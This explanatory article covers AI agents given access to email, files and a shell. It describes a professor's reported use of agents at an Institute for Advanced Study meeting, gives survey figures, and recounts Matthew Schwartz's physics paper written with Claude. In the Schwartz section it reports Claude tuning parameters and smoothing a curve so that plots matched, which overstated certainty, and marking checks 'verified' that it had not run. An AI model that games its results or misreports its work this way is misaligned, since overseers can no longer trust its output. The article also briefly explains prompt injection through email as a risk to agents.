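# The Institute for Advanced Study professor who gave an AI agent access to his email, files and computer

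## What an AI agent can do with an email account, files and a computer

In a podcast of 1 February 2026, David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, described a closed meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Kipping, a senior professor at the meeting said he had given AI agents full access to his email, files and computer, and that the benefits were too great for privacy to matter. About a third of those present said they used such agents too.

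An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as reading mail or running code, to complete a task. A chatbot, by contrast, answers with text and leaves the user to act on it. What an agent can do depends on its permissions, which let it read, change or send things on the user's behalf. "Full access" means permission to read and act across a user's mail, files and computer, not only within one project. Exactly how much access the professor gave his agent is unknown.

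### How an agent works

Most companies that offer agents start from the same few models. As Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, explained to Zewe (2026), in *Q&A*, each company puts its own wrapper around the model: tools that let it act, and storage that keeps a record of what happened. In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to that company's coding agent, the wrapper goes by the name of "harness". The model on its own produces only text, so the harness has to turn some of that text into actions. It does so in a loop:

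1. The harness sends the model the task, along with a list of the available tools.
2. The model writes a request for an action, for instance to search the mailbox for a word or to open a certain file.
3. The harness checks the request against the user's permissions and, if they allow it, carries it out.
4. The harness adds the result to the text so far and sends that text back to the model, which picks the next action.

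The loop stops when the model writes an answer that contains no further request. In an example from Anthropic, a programmer types "fix the failing tests" (tests are small programs that check whether a larger one works). Claude Code might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses these actions itself. Longer jobs can take dozens of actions, and the user can interrupt at any point. Anthropic also offers the loop as a package that other developers can embed in their own programs.

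Everything the agent reads, including file contents and command output, goes into the context window, the text the model works from. With the commercial agents in this account, the model runs on the computers of the provider, the company that runs the model or the agent. When such an agent reads a file, the text is therefore sent to the provider, even if every command runs on the user's laptop.

When the context window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may drop out. If a user types "never send anything without asking me", the model may not follow the instruction, and a later summary may omit it. A permission setting sits outside the model, in the harness, which enforces it whatever the model writes. Claude Code's settings can forbid an action, allow it, or require the user's consent each time. If more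 than one rule matches, a prohibition overrides a consent requirement, and either overrides a rule that allows the action.

### The separate permissions

To let an agent read email, the user usually signs in to Google or Microsoft, sees a list of the permissions the agent's maker is requesting, and approves them. The mail company then issues a token, a string of characters that gives the agent access without a password and that the user can cancel later. Google's read permission covers the whole mailbox and can't be limited to a single correspondent or year. Access to the mailbox can also give access to other accounts, because banks, journals and employers send password-reset links and login codes by email.

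**Sending mail.** An agent with this permission can write to other people from the user's address, under the user's name. Users of Meta's personal agent, Muse, can let it read mail without letting it send any (Meta, 2026). Microsoft has separate permissions for saving drafts and sending mail, but Gmail's permission for managing drafts also covers sending. Google's permissions therefore allow an agent that can save a Gmail draft to send it too. The safeguard is the agent's own approval prompt, a request for the user's consent before the agent takes an action.

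A user typically lets an agent read files by choosing a folder. Claude Code can read the files in the folder where it is started and in its subfolders, and needs further permission for files elsewhere. Starting it in the home folder, rather than in a folder with one paper's code, therefore normally gives it access to all of a person's documents. Claude Code remembers that a user trusts an ordinary project folder, but Anthropic notes that in the home folder it asks again at every launch.

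An agent that can change files can correct a program or rewrite a manuscript, but it can also damage either one. Users check the changes mainly by reading the diff, a line-by-line display of what changed in a file. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version.

**Running shell commands.** The shell is a text interface through which a user or an agent can run any command the account allows, including commands for copying and deleting files, installing software, and downloading or uploading data. Anthropic says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." This is the broadest of the five permissions because it tends to bring the others with it. For example, if a mail program keeps its messages on the same disk, an agent with an unrestricted shell can read them even if the user has refused it access to mail. Changes made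 by shell commands are also harder to undo. The copies that Claude Code saves do not reliably cover them, and cannot reverse anything that has happened on another computer, such as the delivery of an email.

A shell gives an agent wide reach because operating systems assign rights to accounts. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks whether the account it runs under may do so, usually without distinguishing between a person's decision and a program's. An agent that a professor starts from his own login can therefore usually open the same files he can. On macOS, however, a program needs the user's permission before it first opens certain personal folders. The user can also run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces the sandbox on shell commands, separately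 from the permission settings.

None of this requires administrator access, called "root" on Mac and Linux machines. The root account can change the operating system and read every user's files. An agent running under an ordinary login can do neither unless the user enters the administrator's password or has set the computer not to ask for it. This limit matters on a computer shared by a department because it keeps the agent out of colleagues' private files. On a personal laptop, it protects the operating system, which anyone can reinstall, but the agent can still reach the manuscripts, data, mail and saved logins because they belong to the user's own account.

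### A worked example: answering a referee

Suppose that a scientist has submitted a paper and the journal's editor has emailed back two referees' reports. The second referee objects that the paper understates the scatter in a set of 12 measurements, because the code divides the sum of squared deviations by *n*, the number of measurements, where an estimate from a small sample should divide by *n* − 1:

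*s* = √( Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1) )

The scientist tells an agent to find the referee's comments, correct the code, rerun the analysis and draft a reply. After a few turns of the loop the agent has found the line at fault and proposes a change, which the scientist sees as a diff, the old line marked with a minus and the new one with a plus:

```
- scatter = np.std(residuals)
+ scatter = np.std(residuals, ddof=1)
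```

With 12 measurements, the correction multiplies the scatter by √(12/11), an increase of about 4.4 per cent. The job uses nearly every permission described above.

| Step | Permission it uses | What reaches the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Find the editor's letter and the reports | Reading mail | The search results, which may list unrelated messages; the letter and both reports |
| Find the faulty line | Reading files | Names of files in the folder; the text of each file the agent opens |
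| Correct the line | Changing files | Little that is new, since the model itself wrote the correction |
| Rerun the analysis | Running shell commands | Whatever the program prints: results, warnings, error messages |
| Draft the reply | Saving drafts in the mailbox, or changing files if the draft is a document | The draft, which the model wrote, and the editor's address |
| Send the reply | None, if the scientist presses the button | Nothing further |

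The measurements can stay on the laptop. The analysis program reads them from the disk, and only what it prints enters the context window and goes to the provider. But if the agent opens the data file to see how its columns are laid out, which is an ordinary thing for it to do, the measurements it reads go to the provider too. The referee's report goes to the provider at the first step, and its author had no say in that.

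Reading email also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which it wrongly treats text placed in an email, file or web page as an instruction. This can happen because the editor's letter and the scientist's request end up in the same context window, and nothing guarantees that the model will keep them apart. OpenAI warned that attackers might use ChatGPT to access data in apps that a user had connected to it, Tech Brew (2026) reported in January.

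Under least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. Applied strictly, the rule would greatly reduce the agent's access in this example. The scientist could save the reports into the project folder by hand and paste the finished reply into an email, so the agent would need only that folder and a sandboxed shell, with no access to mail. This would take a few minutes of the scientist's time on this task and every later one, which is part of the time people hope to save by using an agent. Standing access to mail, files and a shell means the scientist doesn't have to decide on permissions each time, but during any one task the agent has many permissions it does not need.

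The agent can check some of its own work by seeing whether the program runs. Isola told Zewe that agents have so far succeeded most with code, where they can try a solution, test it and try again. Rerunning the program does not settle whether the referee was right about the statistics or whether the reply concedes too much.

### Claude Code, Cursor and the personal agents of late 2026

Claude Code and Cursor, both tools for programmers, were two well-known agents of this kind in January 2026. Claude Code, on general release since May 2025, ran in the terminal, the window where a user types shell commands, and could also do many other tasks, such as searching files or writing documents. Cursor, made by the company Anysphere, was a code editor with a built-in agent. It showed proposed changes as diffs and let the user choose among models from several providers. Text from a Cursor user's files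 passed through Anysphere's servers on its way to the model, so both Anysphere and the model's provider could be handling it. Neither product was designed for reading email, and a user who wanted that had to connect a mail service.

How often such an agent asks for permission depends on its settings. Anthropic promises on its Claude Code product page that the agent needs explicit permission before it changes files or runs commands. That describes the manual mode, but by late 2026 new versions of Claude Code started in an "auto" mode instead. Anthropic explains that in this mode a second model reviews most actions in the user's place and blocks those it classes as risky.

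Businesses had begun to adopt agents before the Princeton meeting. A November 2025 report by MIT's Sloan School of Management and Boston Consulting Group, which Zewe cites, found that 35 per cent of the businesses surveyed had deployed them and another 44 per cent planned to soon. Agents for everyone else arrived in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September, free for most uses. Muse can send email, fill in forms, book travel and make purchases, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It runs on a virtual machine, in effect a separate computer for each user in Meta's data centres, which stores the user's data and login details. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a second program, Sentinel, checks each action that Muse proposes and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Meta lists sending an email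 and making a purchase among the actions that need the user's consent.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which work inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI says a Dot uses read-only tools when it looks into something unprompted. Users can also write rules that block an action or require approval for it. When Claude Code runs on a laptop, the files stay with the user and it sends pieces of them to the provider. With Muse and Dots, the agent's computer is instead in the cloud, and the user connects accounts to it.

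More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Setting up an account is a weak sign of use. In the first weeks, a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. OpenAI first offered Dots to individual subscribers on a $100-a-month plan. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. When Dots launched in September, they were off for large organisations until an administrator switched them on. Since December they have been on by default, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in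 ChatGPT*.

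## What David Kipping reported from the meeting

David Kipping studies planets around other stars at Columbia University, where he leads the Cool Worlds Lab. He also hosts the *Cool Worlds Podcast*, on which he usually interviews another scientist. The episode of 1 February 2026, "We Need To Talk About AI", had no guest. On the podcast's page, Kipping wrote that he had spent the week visiting the Institute for Advanced Study and that one meeting "shook me so much I felt compelled to make this special episode".

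The Institute is a small research centre, independent of Princeton University, where Albert Einstein and Kurt Gödel were professors. If Kipping's account is accurate, a senior scientist there gave an AI agent access to his email, which is more interesting than an enthusiast doing the same.

### How the account reached the public

Everything outsiders know about the professor's arrangement comes from Kipping, who recalled on the podcast what the professor had said in a closed meeting a few days earlier. Decrypt, a news site, reported on the podcast. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, a paraphrase on DEV Community, where programmers publish their own posts, is the longest written version. It is the only known written source for several details, including the size of the audience, the share who raised their hands, the names of the tools and the monthly cost.

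The post's last line mistakenly dates the meeting to 2025. In an episode released on 1 February 2026, Kipping described a visit he had made that week, which puts the meeting in late January. The post also mentions that Kipping had solved an integral with ChatGPT 5.2, which OpenAI released only in December 2025.

The writer's quotation marks are a bigger problem, because they don't always enclose something a person said. The writer contrasts "I use it for proofreading" with "I gave it root access to my servers", but both phrases look like the writer's own labels, one for Kipping's habits and one for the professor's. When "root access" first comes up, the writer adds "in Unix terms", which also reads like a programmer's explanation. Claude Code and Cursor don't need root access to work on one person's mail and documents, and there is no good evidence that the professor granted it.

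*The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026), published in *Science* magazine, confirms part of Kipping's account. It names the Institute among major institutions that had "rushed to hold meetings" on language models and AI agents, but does not report what anyone said at them. Neither the Institute nor any other participant is known to have published an account of the meeting Kipping attended. Kipping withheld the professor's name, so outsiders cannot ask him which settings he used or whether he agrees with how Kipping described his views.

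Kipping is a fairly good witness on the central facts. He heard the professor himself, spoke within days, and told the story under his own name. But he was working from memory, with no guest to press him on the details. Even more detail was probably lost when a writer condensed his long monologue into a dramatic essay. The claim that the professor gave agents access to his email, files and computer is therefore much more reliable than any particular sentence attributed to him.

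### Who was in the room

According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, Kipping had driven to Princeton to give an astronomy talk. The next day he stopped by the Institute out of habit and walked into the meeting, which a senior professor of astrophysics had called to discuss what AI was doing to science. The professor spoke for about 40 minutes, a historian commented over Zoom, and a general discussion followed. When the historian told the participants that they were living through a historic moment and that someone should document it, people laughed, but Kipping did not.

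About 30 people attended. Some had written the software behind well-known simulations of how galaxies form (the post names Enzo, Illustris and Gadget), which can run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code. These attendees can judge claims about programming better than most people. They also spend much of their working lives on code, so a coding agent is more useful to them than to an astronomer who mainly builds instruments or teaches.

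The professor opened by claiming that AI was an order of magnitude better than humans at writing code. Nobody objected, though "an order of magnitude better" could refer to speed, the number of errors or something else. He then estimated that AI could do about 90 per cent of his intellectual work, but allowed that it might be 60 or 99, which would leave him anywhere from 40 per cent of the work to 1 per cent. The estimate shows how impressed he was, but it is not a measurement.

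The post's most concrete example of what AI could do is Kipping's own. He had an integral that Mathematica, a standard program for symbolic mathematics, could not solve. ChatGPT 5.2 solved it and wrote out the substitutions that led to the answer. A numerical check, which compares the formula with a directly computed value of the integral, confirmed the result. As described, the task needed no access to Kipping's email or files, because he could type the integral into a chat window.

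The professor told the meeting that he got his results only after a great deal of trial and error, which included typing at the model in capital letters. By this account, most people try once, get rubbish and give up, while those who persist gain a large advantage. The writer concludes that the Institute called the meeting to speed up the adoption of AI. Kipping may have thought so too, but the Institute's own purpose is not on record.

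### The access he gave, the tools and the bill

The professor's agents could reach his email, files, servers and calendars, according to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*. He mainly used Claude and Cursor, with OpenAI's GPT models as a backup. He started with Cursor and moved towards Claude as he came to trust the agents more. "Claude" probably means Claude Code, since the post describes it splitting a job among several sub-agents working in parallel. It could also mean Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that Anthropic had just released for general office work.

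Kipping did not say in his account how the agents reached the professor's mail. The professor could look up the permissions he had granted and cancel the access token if he had connected his mail service to the agents, but not if they used the shell to read messages stored on his laptop.

The agent's access to servers is harder to interpret. At a research institute, a server is often a large shared machine that a whole group uses to store data and run simulations. Scientists usually log in to it from their laptops with a key, a small file that takes the place of a password. An agent that can run shell commands on the laptop may be able to use the same key, in which case the professor would not have had to decide separately to give it access to the server. The agent could then do whatever his account allows there, which might include changing his group's data.

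"Full access" could describe two arrangements. In one, the agent can read all the professor's mail and files but must ask him before it sends a message, deletes anything or runs a command on a server. In the other, it does all of this without asking. Both expose the same text to the provider. If the agent makes a mistake, the professor can usually refuse the action under the first arrangement, but under the second the agent may have emailed a colleague or destroyed a file before he notices. The post's phrase, "complete control of his digital life", suggests the second, but it may be the writer's own wording.

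The professor paid for all this himself, spending hundreds of dollars a month, or between $2,400 and about $12,000 a year. The post also compares the cost of a doctoral student, about $100,000 a year in salary, health insurance and tuition, with that of a $20-a-month subscription to a model. The $20 figure is too low by a factor of ten or more in the professor's case, since he was spending at least $200 a month. His agents still cost far less than a student, not counting the hours he spent learning to use them. Hundreds of dollars a month would be a serious expense for a graduate student or a young postdoc.

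He paid with his own money, which also suggests that he used personal accounts. If so, he had agreed to the provider's terms as an individual, and the Institute may have had no contract covering the mail and data that his agents read. By contrast, in *AI Survey Questions and Results*, a 2026 survey of policy researchers by the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), 48 per cent accessed AI tools through a licence held by their university or employer.

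### His answers on privacy and ethics

Someone in the room asked the professor about privacy and whether he had at least read the terms of service. According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, he replied that he did not care, because the advantage was so large that the loss of privacy was irrelevant. This wording comes through two retellings, but it matches the gist of Kipping's report.

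The professor accepted that he was losing privacy and judged the exchange worthwhile. He did not argue that the companies would protect his data or that he had limited what they could see. Many people make the same exchange when they use a phone or a free email account, and an adult may reasonably make it about his own affairs. To judge it, however, he needed some idea of what he was giving up. His reply implies that he had not read the terms, in which case he did not know how long each company kept his text, who could look at it or whether it could be used to train a later model. He could be right that the benefit exceeded any likely loss, but he had not worked out the loss. His mailbox also held messages from other people, and he had no right to give up their privacy for them.

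Participants then raised ethical concerns about job losses, AI's energy use and effect on the climate, and the concentration of power among billionaires. The professor acknowledged each concern and again answered that the advantage was too great. Kipping summed up the mood in the room as "ethics be damned".

The two answers sound alike but defend different decisions. Jobs, energy and the power of a few rich men are objections to using AI at all, and they would apply equally if the professor had confined his agent to a single folder. Only the question about privacy concerned the access he had granted. Nobody in the account asks what would happen if an agent deleted the wrong files, wrote to the wrong person or obeyed an instruction that a stranger had hidden in an email. Accepting the loss of privacy does not address those dangers, which depend far more on the agent's permissions than on the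 provider's promises.

Kipping attributed this attitude to competition, using the image of the forbidden fruit, with the AI companies as the serpent. A laboratory that refuses AI falls behind one that accepts it, so each has a reason to accept it whatever the others do. A single astrophysicist who abstains also does almost nothing to reduce the world's demand for electricity, yet bears the full disadvantage of abstaining. But if every laboratory reasons this way, the combined harm may be large, and none will have gained an advantage over the rest. This reasoning also doesn't justify giving an agent full access, because a laboratory can keep up with its rivals by using one with narrow permissions, unless the wide permissions are what makes the work faster.

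Over lunch, the conversation moved to how investors would get their money back. One idea was that AI companies would keep prices low until scientists had lost the skill to work without AI, then raise them to thousands of dollars a month. Another was that a provider might claim a share of any patent from research done with its models, perhaps 10, 20 or even 50 per cent. This was speculation, and no company in the account had claimed such a share. But such a change would appear in the terms of service, and a user who does not read them would be slow to notice it.

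Kipping uses AI himself. He feeds his papers to GPT for proofreading, pastes in error messages when his code fails, and uses AI to search the literature and compute derivatives. For his YouTube channel, which has about a million and a half subscribers, he uses it to clean up sound, transcribe speech and check facts. He does not consider himself a power user, but he said he would probably not work with a student who refused on principle to use AI. He feared a world in which machines produce results that no human understands.

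By this account, Kipping was most shocked to hear people voice worries he had thought were his alone, while the rest of the room nodded. Sokol found something similar elsewhere in astrophysics, where comparisons of AI with human researchers had gone from "an underground whisper" to open discussion. The episode was thus mainly about the future of science, and the professor's mailbox was one striking detail in it, which may be why so little is known about how he had set up his agents.

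### The show of hands

After the professor described his arrangement, roughly a third of the room raised their hands to say they did the same. About 30 people were present, so that would be around eight to twelve.

The exact question is not on record, so it is unclear what a raised hand meant. A scientist who ran Claude Code in one project folder could truthfully have raised a hand if asked who else used these agents, but not if asked who else had given an agent access to their email. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* condenses the response to "us too", which could answer either question. Nobody recorded how much access each of the ten had granted.

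Even with a clear question, 30 people are too few to say much about scientists in general. If they had been a random sample of astrophysicists and exactly ten had raised their hands, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would be 19 to 51 per cent (using the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples). They were also not a random sample. They had chosen to attend a meeting about AI, called by a colleague who was enthusiastic about it, and some of them wrote large programs for a living.

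The setting could have pushed the count up or down. People admit to a doubtful practice more easily after a senior professor has done so, and some may have wanted to look up to date. Others may have kept quiet about what they did with their mail. Sokol found similar reticence when he sat in on a discussion of AI among scientists and students at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, deputy director of the centre's AI group, was one of the most sceptical participants. In his office the next day, he told Sokol that he could turn much of what he discussed with students into a prompt and get results much faster, which he had not wanted to say in front of them.

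By the same count, about 20 of the 30 did not raise their hands, which does not fit well with the post's claim that "the room concurred" with the professor's view of ethics. Silence in a meeting can mean agreement, but it can also come from politeness or a wish for the meeting to end.

### What surveys show about other scientists

By January 2026, scientists commonly used AI in some form. Offner (2026), in *AI Reaches for the Stars*, cites a 2024 survey by the American Astronomical Society in which 33 per cent of respondents used AI for writing and 48 per cent for programming. Those figures are now out of date and mostly concern chatbots. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) cites other figures from the same period. In a nationally representative survey of American academic scientists, 65 per cent used AI tools in their research at least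 some of the time. At one large institute, 43.2 per cent of respondents used AI to help write code.

Fewer scientists used agents. The most detailed figures come from *Coding agents in the social sciences* (Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2026), an Anthropic survey of 1,260 economists, political scientists, psychologists and other quantitative researchers. One in five said they used a coding agent such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor from the command line more than once a week. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, had recruited the respondents for a study that offered free accounts, so the sample probably leaned towards people who were curious about AI. But the question left out anyone who used agents only through a desktop app.

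Yang (2026), in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, looked for signs of use in public code instead of asking people. By default, Claude Code lists itself as co-author when it saves a change to a programmer's code. Yang matched researchers' public profiles to their accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found 15,933 recently published scientists with active accounts. By February 2026, 331 of them had saved public changes made with Claude Code. This count is a minimum, because it misses private projects, other companies' agents and everyone who has switched off the co-author label. Yang expected the share to reach about 10 per cent by the end of 2026 if growth continued at the same rate.

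| Source | Who, and when | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show of hands | About 30 people at the Institute, January 2026 | Unclear | About a third |
| Anthropic | 1,260 quantitative social scientists, February–March 2026 | Any use of generative AI in research | 81% |
| Anthropic | The same people | A command-line coding agent, more than once a week | 20% |
| APPAM | Policy researchers, spring 2026 | A general-purpose AI assistant, in the past 12 months | 84% |
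| APPAM | The same people | An AI coding tool or agent, in the past 12 months | 29% |
| Yang | 15,933 scientists with active GitHub accounts, to February 2026 | Public code changes made with Claude Code | 2.1% |

If the people who raised their hands in Princeton meant only that they use agents, a third is high but not astonishing. In Anthropic's sample, 39 per cent of economists used a coding agent every week, compared with 25 per cent of political scientists and 4 per cent of education researchers. Researchers at top universities were 40 per cent more likely than others to use one. Astrophysicists who write simulation software could easily use agents at a rate closer to the economists' than to the average.

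The professor's seniority makes him more unusual, at least by Anthropic's figures. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents weekly, but the rate among tenured professors was less than half that. Yang found that newcomers and senior scientists both used Claude Code more than scientists three to ten years past their first publication. The two results may be compatible, because Yang looked only at people with active GitHub accounts. The senior scientists in that group still wrote code themselves, whereas many tenured social scientists leave the programming to their students. A professor of astrophysics who still programs would be more like the senior scientists Yang studied.

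Anthropic also asked respondents what they expected from AI, on scales from 1 to 10. When asked whether it made social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers, 88 per cent chose a number above 5. Seventy per cent gave a lower score when asked whether it would make the social sciences better. The professor expressed the same view more bluntly, since he too saw a large gain for the individual and drawbacks for everyone else. Unlike him, most respondents had not given an agent regular access to anything.

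None of these figures shows how many scientists had let an agent into their email. Anthropic asked about tools that run analysis code, APPAM's categories group coding tools with agents, and Yang could see only code. Someone who uses Claude Code every day in a folder of survey data counts as a user in all three, and so does someone who has connected it to 20 years of email. If the people who raised their hands in Princeton meant that they had also given an agent their mailbox, there is no survey to compare them with.

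There is less evidence about astronomers in particular. In 2025 *Astronomy & Astrophysics*, a leading European journal, surveyed nearly 3,000 of them in 69 countries. The journal's *A&A community survey reveals strong support for quality, fairness and human oversight* (2026) reports that they preferred human judgement to automation. But the survey was about scientific publishing, and astronomers who want human referees might still let an agent sort their email.

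Sokol's interviews give a better idea of daily practice, though not of numbers. By the spring of 2026, many of the astrophysicists he describes were having agents such as Claude or Codex search the literature, write code and applications for telescope time, and do first readings of their peers' proposals. They mainly worried that a flood of easily made papers would overwhelm the journals and make it harder to tell good scientists from bad, and that students would never learn to think through a problem for themselves. Privacy was not among their main worries, so setting it aside may have been less unusual than the professor's openness about doing so.

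The American Astronomical Society has told its members that its journals will soon require a statement on the use of AI with every new submission. The rule covers AI used anywhere in preparing a manuscript, including its text, code and figures, but not the general use of AI in research. An astronomer whose agent corrected the code for a paper may have to disclose that, but would not have to disclose that the agent could read all of his email.

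## A physics paper written with Claude: how large the benefit is and what access it needs

The professor set privacy aside because the advantage was so large, but he left no public record of what his agents had done for him. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, has published a detailed account of his own work with AI. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation and the resulting paper. Anthropic published his account, *Vibe physics: The AI grad student*, on its science blog in March 2026. His project may have helped prompt the Princeton meeting that Kipping attended. Schwartz visited the Institute in January and writes that it held an "emergency meeting" on language models soon afterwards. He doesn't say whether this was the same meeting, but the dates fit.

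### The calculation

When physicists collide electrons with positrons, they describe the spray of particles that comes out with a few summary numbers. One of these, the C-parameter, depends on how the particles' momentum is shared among three perpendicular directions. If the shares are *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and *λ*₃, which add up to 1, then

*C* = 3(*λ*₁*λ*₂ + *λ*₂*λ*₃ + *λ*₃*λ*₁)

Particles that all fly along one line give shares of 1, 0 and 0, so *C* = 0. A spray that is the same in every direction gives *C* = 1. Three particles reach at most *C* = 3/4, when they fly apart at 120 degrees with equal energies and the shares are ½, ½ and 0.

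The simplest approximation allows only three particles, so it predicts a nonzero rate of collisions just below *C* = 3/4 and none above it. The next approximation allows a fourth particle, but it contains terms such as ln²(*C* − 3/4), which grow without limit as *C* falls towards 3/4. Physicists call such a point a Sudakov shoulder. They correct the prediction by resummation, which adds up the largest of these terms from every order of approximation and produces a smooth curve. Schwartz (2026) did this for the C-parameter in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*. According to the abstract, Claude did all the calculations and the numerical analysis and prepared the manuscript.

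Schwartz picked the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself, and he and others had already worked out the method for similar quantities. He judged it to be at the level of a second-year graduate student. When he asked the leading models for the whole paper in one prompt, they all failed. He then made it a rule to give Claude Code only written instructions, never edit its files, and never paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on text from GPT and Gemini.

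The three models drew up a plan of 102 tasks. Claude Code worked through it in a project folder, writing a summary of each task to a file and reading the earlier summaries before continuing. It also compiled EVENT2, an old simulation program, and ran it to compare the formulas with simulated collisions. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and a 20-page draft.

### What Schwartz caught

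The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. One plot had a band around the curve to show its uncertainty, which physicists estimate by varying certain arbitrary choices in the calculation. Schwartz had asked for three kinds of variation. Claude dropped one for being too large and then altered the curve to make it smoother, so the plot made the result look more certain than the calculation supported.

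The worst mistake was in the formula that every later result depended on. The formula splits the calculation into parts that a physicist can compute separately: the initial collision, the three jets of particles and the low-energy radiation between them. Claude had taken a piece of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and then needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. Once he told Claude which part to derive again, it corrected the formula and redid the results.

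Claude also made many smaller mistakes. It claimed that low-energy radiation raises *C* in proportion to its energy, when the increase depends on the square of the radiation's momentum out of the plane of the jets. It wrote "verified" about things it had not checked, and one of its verification documents contained coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work, and GPT solved the hardest integral. Even so, he found terms that all three had missed. A physicist who could not have done the calculation alone would probably have published the wrong formula.

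### How much time he saved

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a second-year student. Finishing in two weeks is roughly 6 to 11 times faster than the first estimate and 26 to 52 times faster than the second. His figure of "tenfold" therefore fits the comparison with working alone, near the top of that range. Retellings differ because their writers choose different comparisons. Sokol gives a year, while Pattison (2026), in *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*, Harvard's report on an April 2026 panel discussion, opens with about four months.

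For the two weeks, Schwartz counts 270 sessions with Claude, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts and about 50 to 60 hours of his own supervision.

His estimate is an expert's guess about his own speed, since nobody repeated the calculation without AI. He had also picked a problem with an established method and a clear end point, which suits a model, and the company that published his account sells the product. But his rules slowed him down, because he spent many messages asking Claude to move labels and rewrite sentences that he could have changed himself.

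His output hasn't grown tenfold, despite the gain on this paper. By March he was doing all his research with language models and usually had four or five projects running at once. When people asked why he wasn't publishing a paper every two weeks, he said he didn't see why he should. He was learning a lot and trying ambitious problems, mostly without success.

Other scientists describe similar gains. Pattison mentions a group that used AI to scan the fine structure of brain tissue seven times faster. In Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist David Shih says Claude did all the hands-on work a student would normally have done on one of his projects. These are the scientists' own estimates, and people whose projects went badly are less likely to publicise them. But even a threefold gain would mean Schwartz finished in two weeks what would otherwise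 have taken six, so the professor had good reason to think the advantage was large.

### What each permission added

Schwartz advises scientists to move from chat windows to agents. For him, the "real phase transition" came when he ran Claude Code with features such as access to files and terminal commands.

**The project folder** served as Claude's memory. The project produced far more text than fits in a context window, and Schwartz found that models do better when they can look information up than when they have to keep it in context. With a chatbot, he would have had to keep the notes himself and paste the relevant ones into each conversation.

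The shell let Claude compile programs, run them, read the error messages and try again. Without it, Schwartz would have had to run each script himself and give Claude the results. The simulations took about 40 hours of computing time.

Schwartz does not mention giving Claude access to his email, and the project had no obvious use for it. Claude needed published papers, an old simulation program and his instructions. Its access to the rest of his computer is less clear. Schwartz doesn't mention a sandbox, so Claude's shell may have been able to open files well outside the project folder. But the work he describes took place in that folder, and he could have copied in any paper or program he kept elsewhere. The tasks Shih lists (writing code, running experiments, generating data, making plots, helping with the paper) also don't seem to require wider access.

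A better argument for giving an agent access to email is that it might help with the work that keeps senior scientists from research. Rao (2026), in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, complains that established astrophysicists are busy with grant and telescope proposals, hiring, refereeing and correcting manuscripts, which leaves little time for astrophysics. Much of that work arrives by email, so an agent that could read and answer it might save them time that a coding agent can't. Rao's own examples are more modest, though. One astronomer used ChatGPT and Gemini to help edit and format a paper he wrote alone, which he could do by pasting in the text.

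Handing email to an agent can also save only a limited amount of time. If a professor works 50 hours a week and spends 10 of them on email, an agent that took over all of it would raise his research time from 40 hours to 50. That 25 per cent gain is worth having but far short of tenfold, and in practice he would still have to read and check some of the mail.

### The argument from competition

A small model shows how the competition Kipping described can push everyone into a choice that none of them wanted.

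Two research groups compete for the same grants and jobs, and each starts with a payoff of 5. An agent brings its user a benefit *g* in better research, whatever the rival does, and a cost *c* in privacy, risk and lost training for students. If only one group uses an agent, it also takes an amount *s* from the other's share. With *g* = 1, *c* = 2 and *s* = 3, the first group's payoffs are:

| | Rival declines | Rival accepts |
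|---|---|---|
| **Group declines** | 5 | 2 |
| **Group accepts** | 7 | 4 |

Each group does better by accepting, whatever its rival does, so both accept and end up with 4, although they would have had 5 if both had declined. This happens whenever *g* < *c* < *g* + *s*. If *g* is larger than *c*, both groups accept and are better off than if both had declined. If *c* is larger than *g* + *s*, neither accepts.

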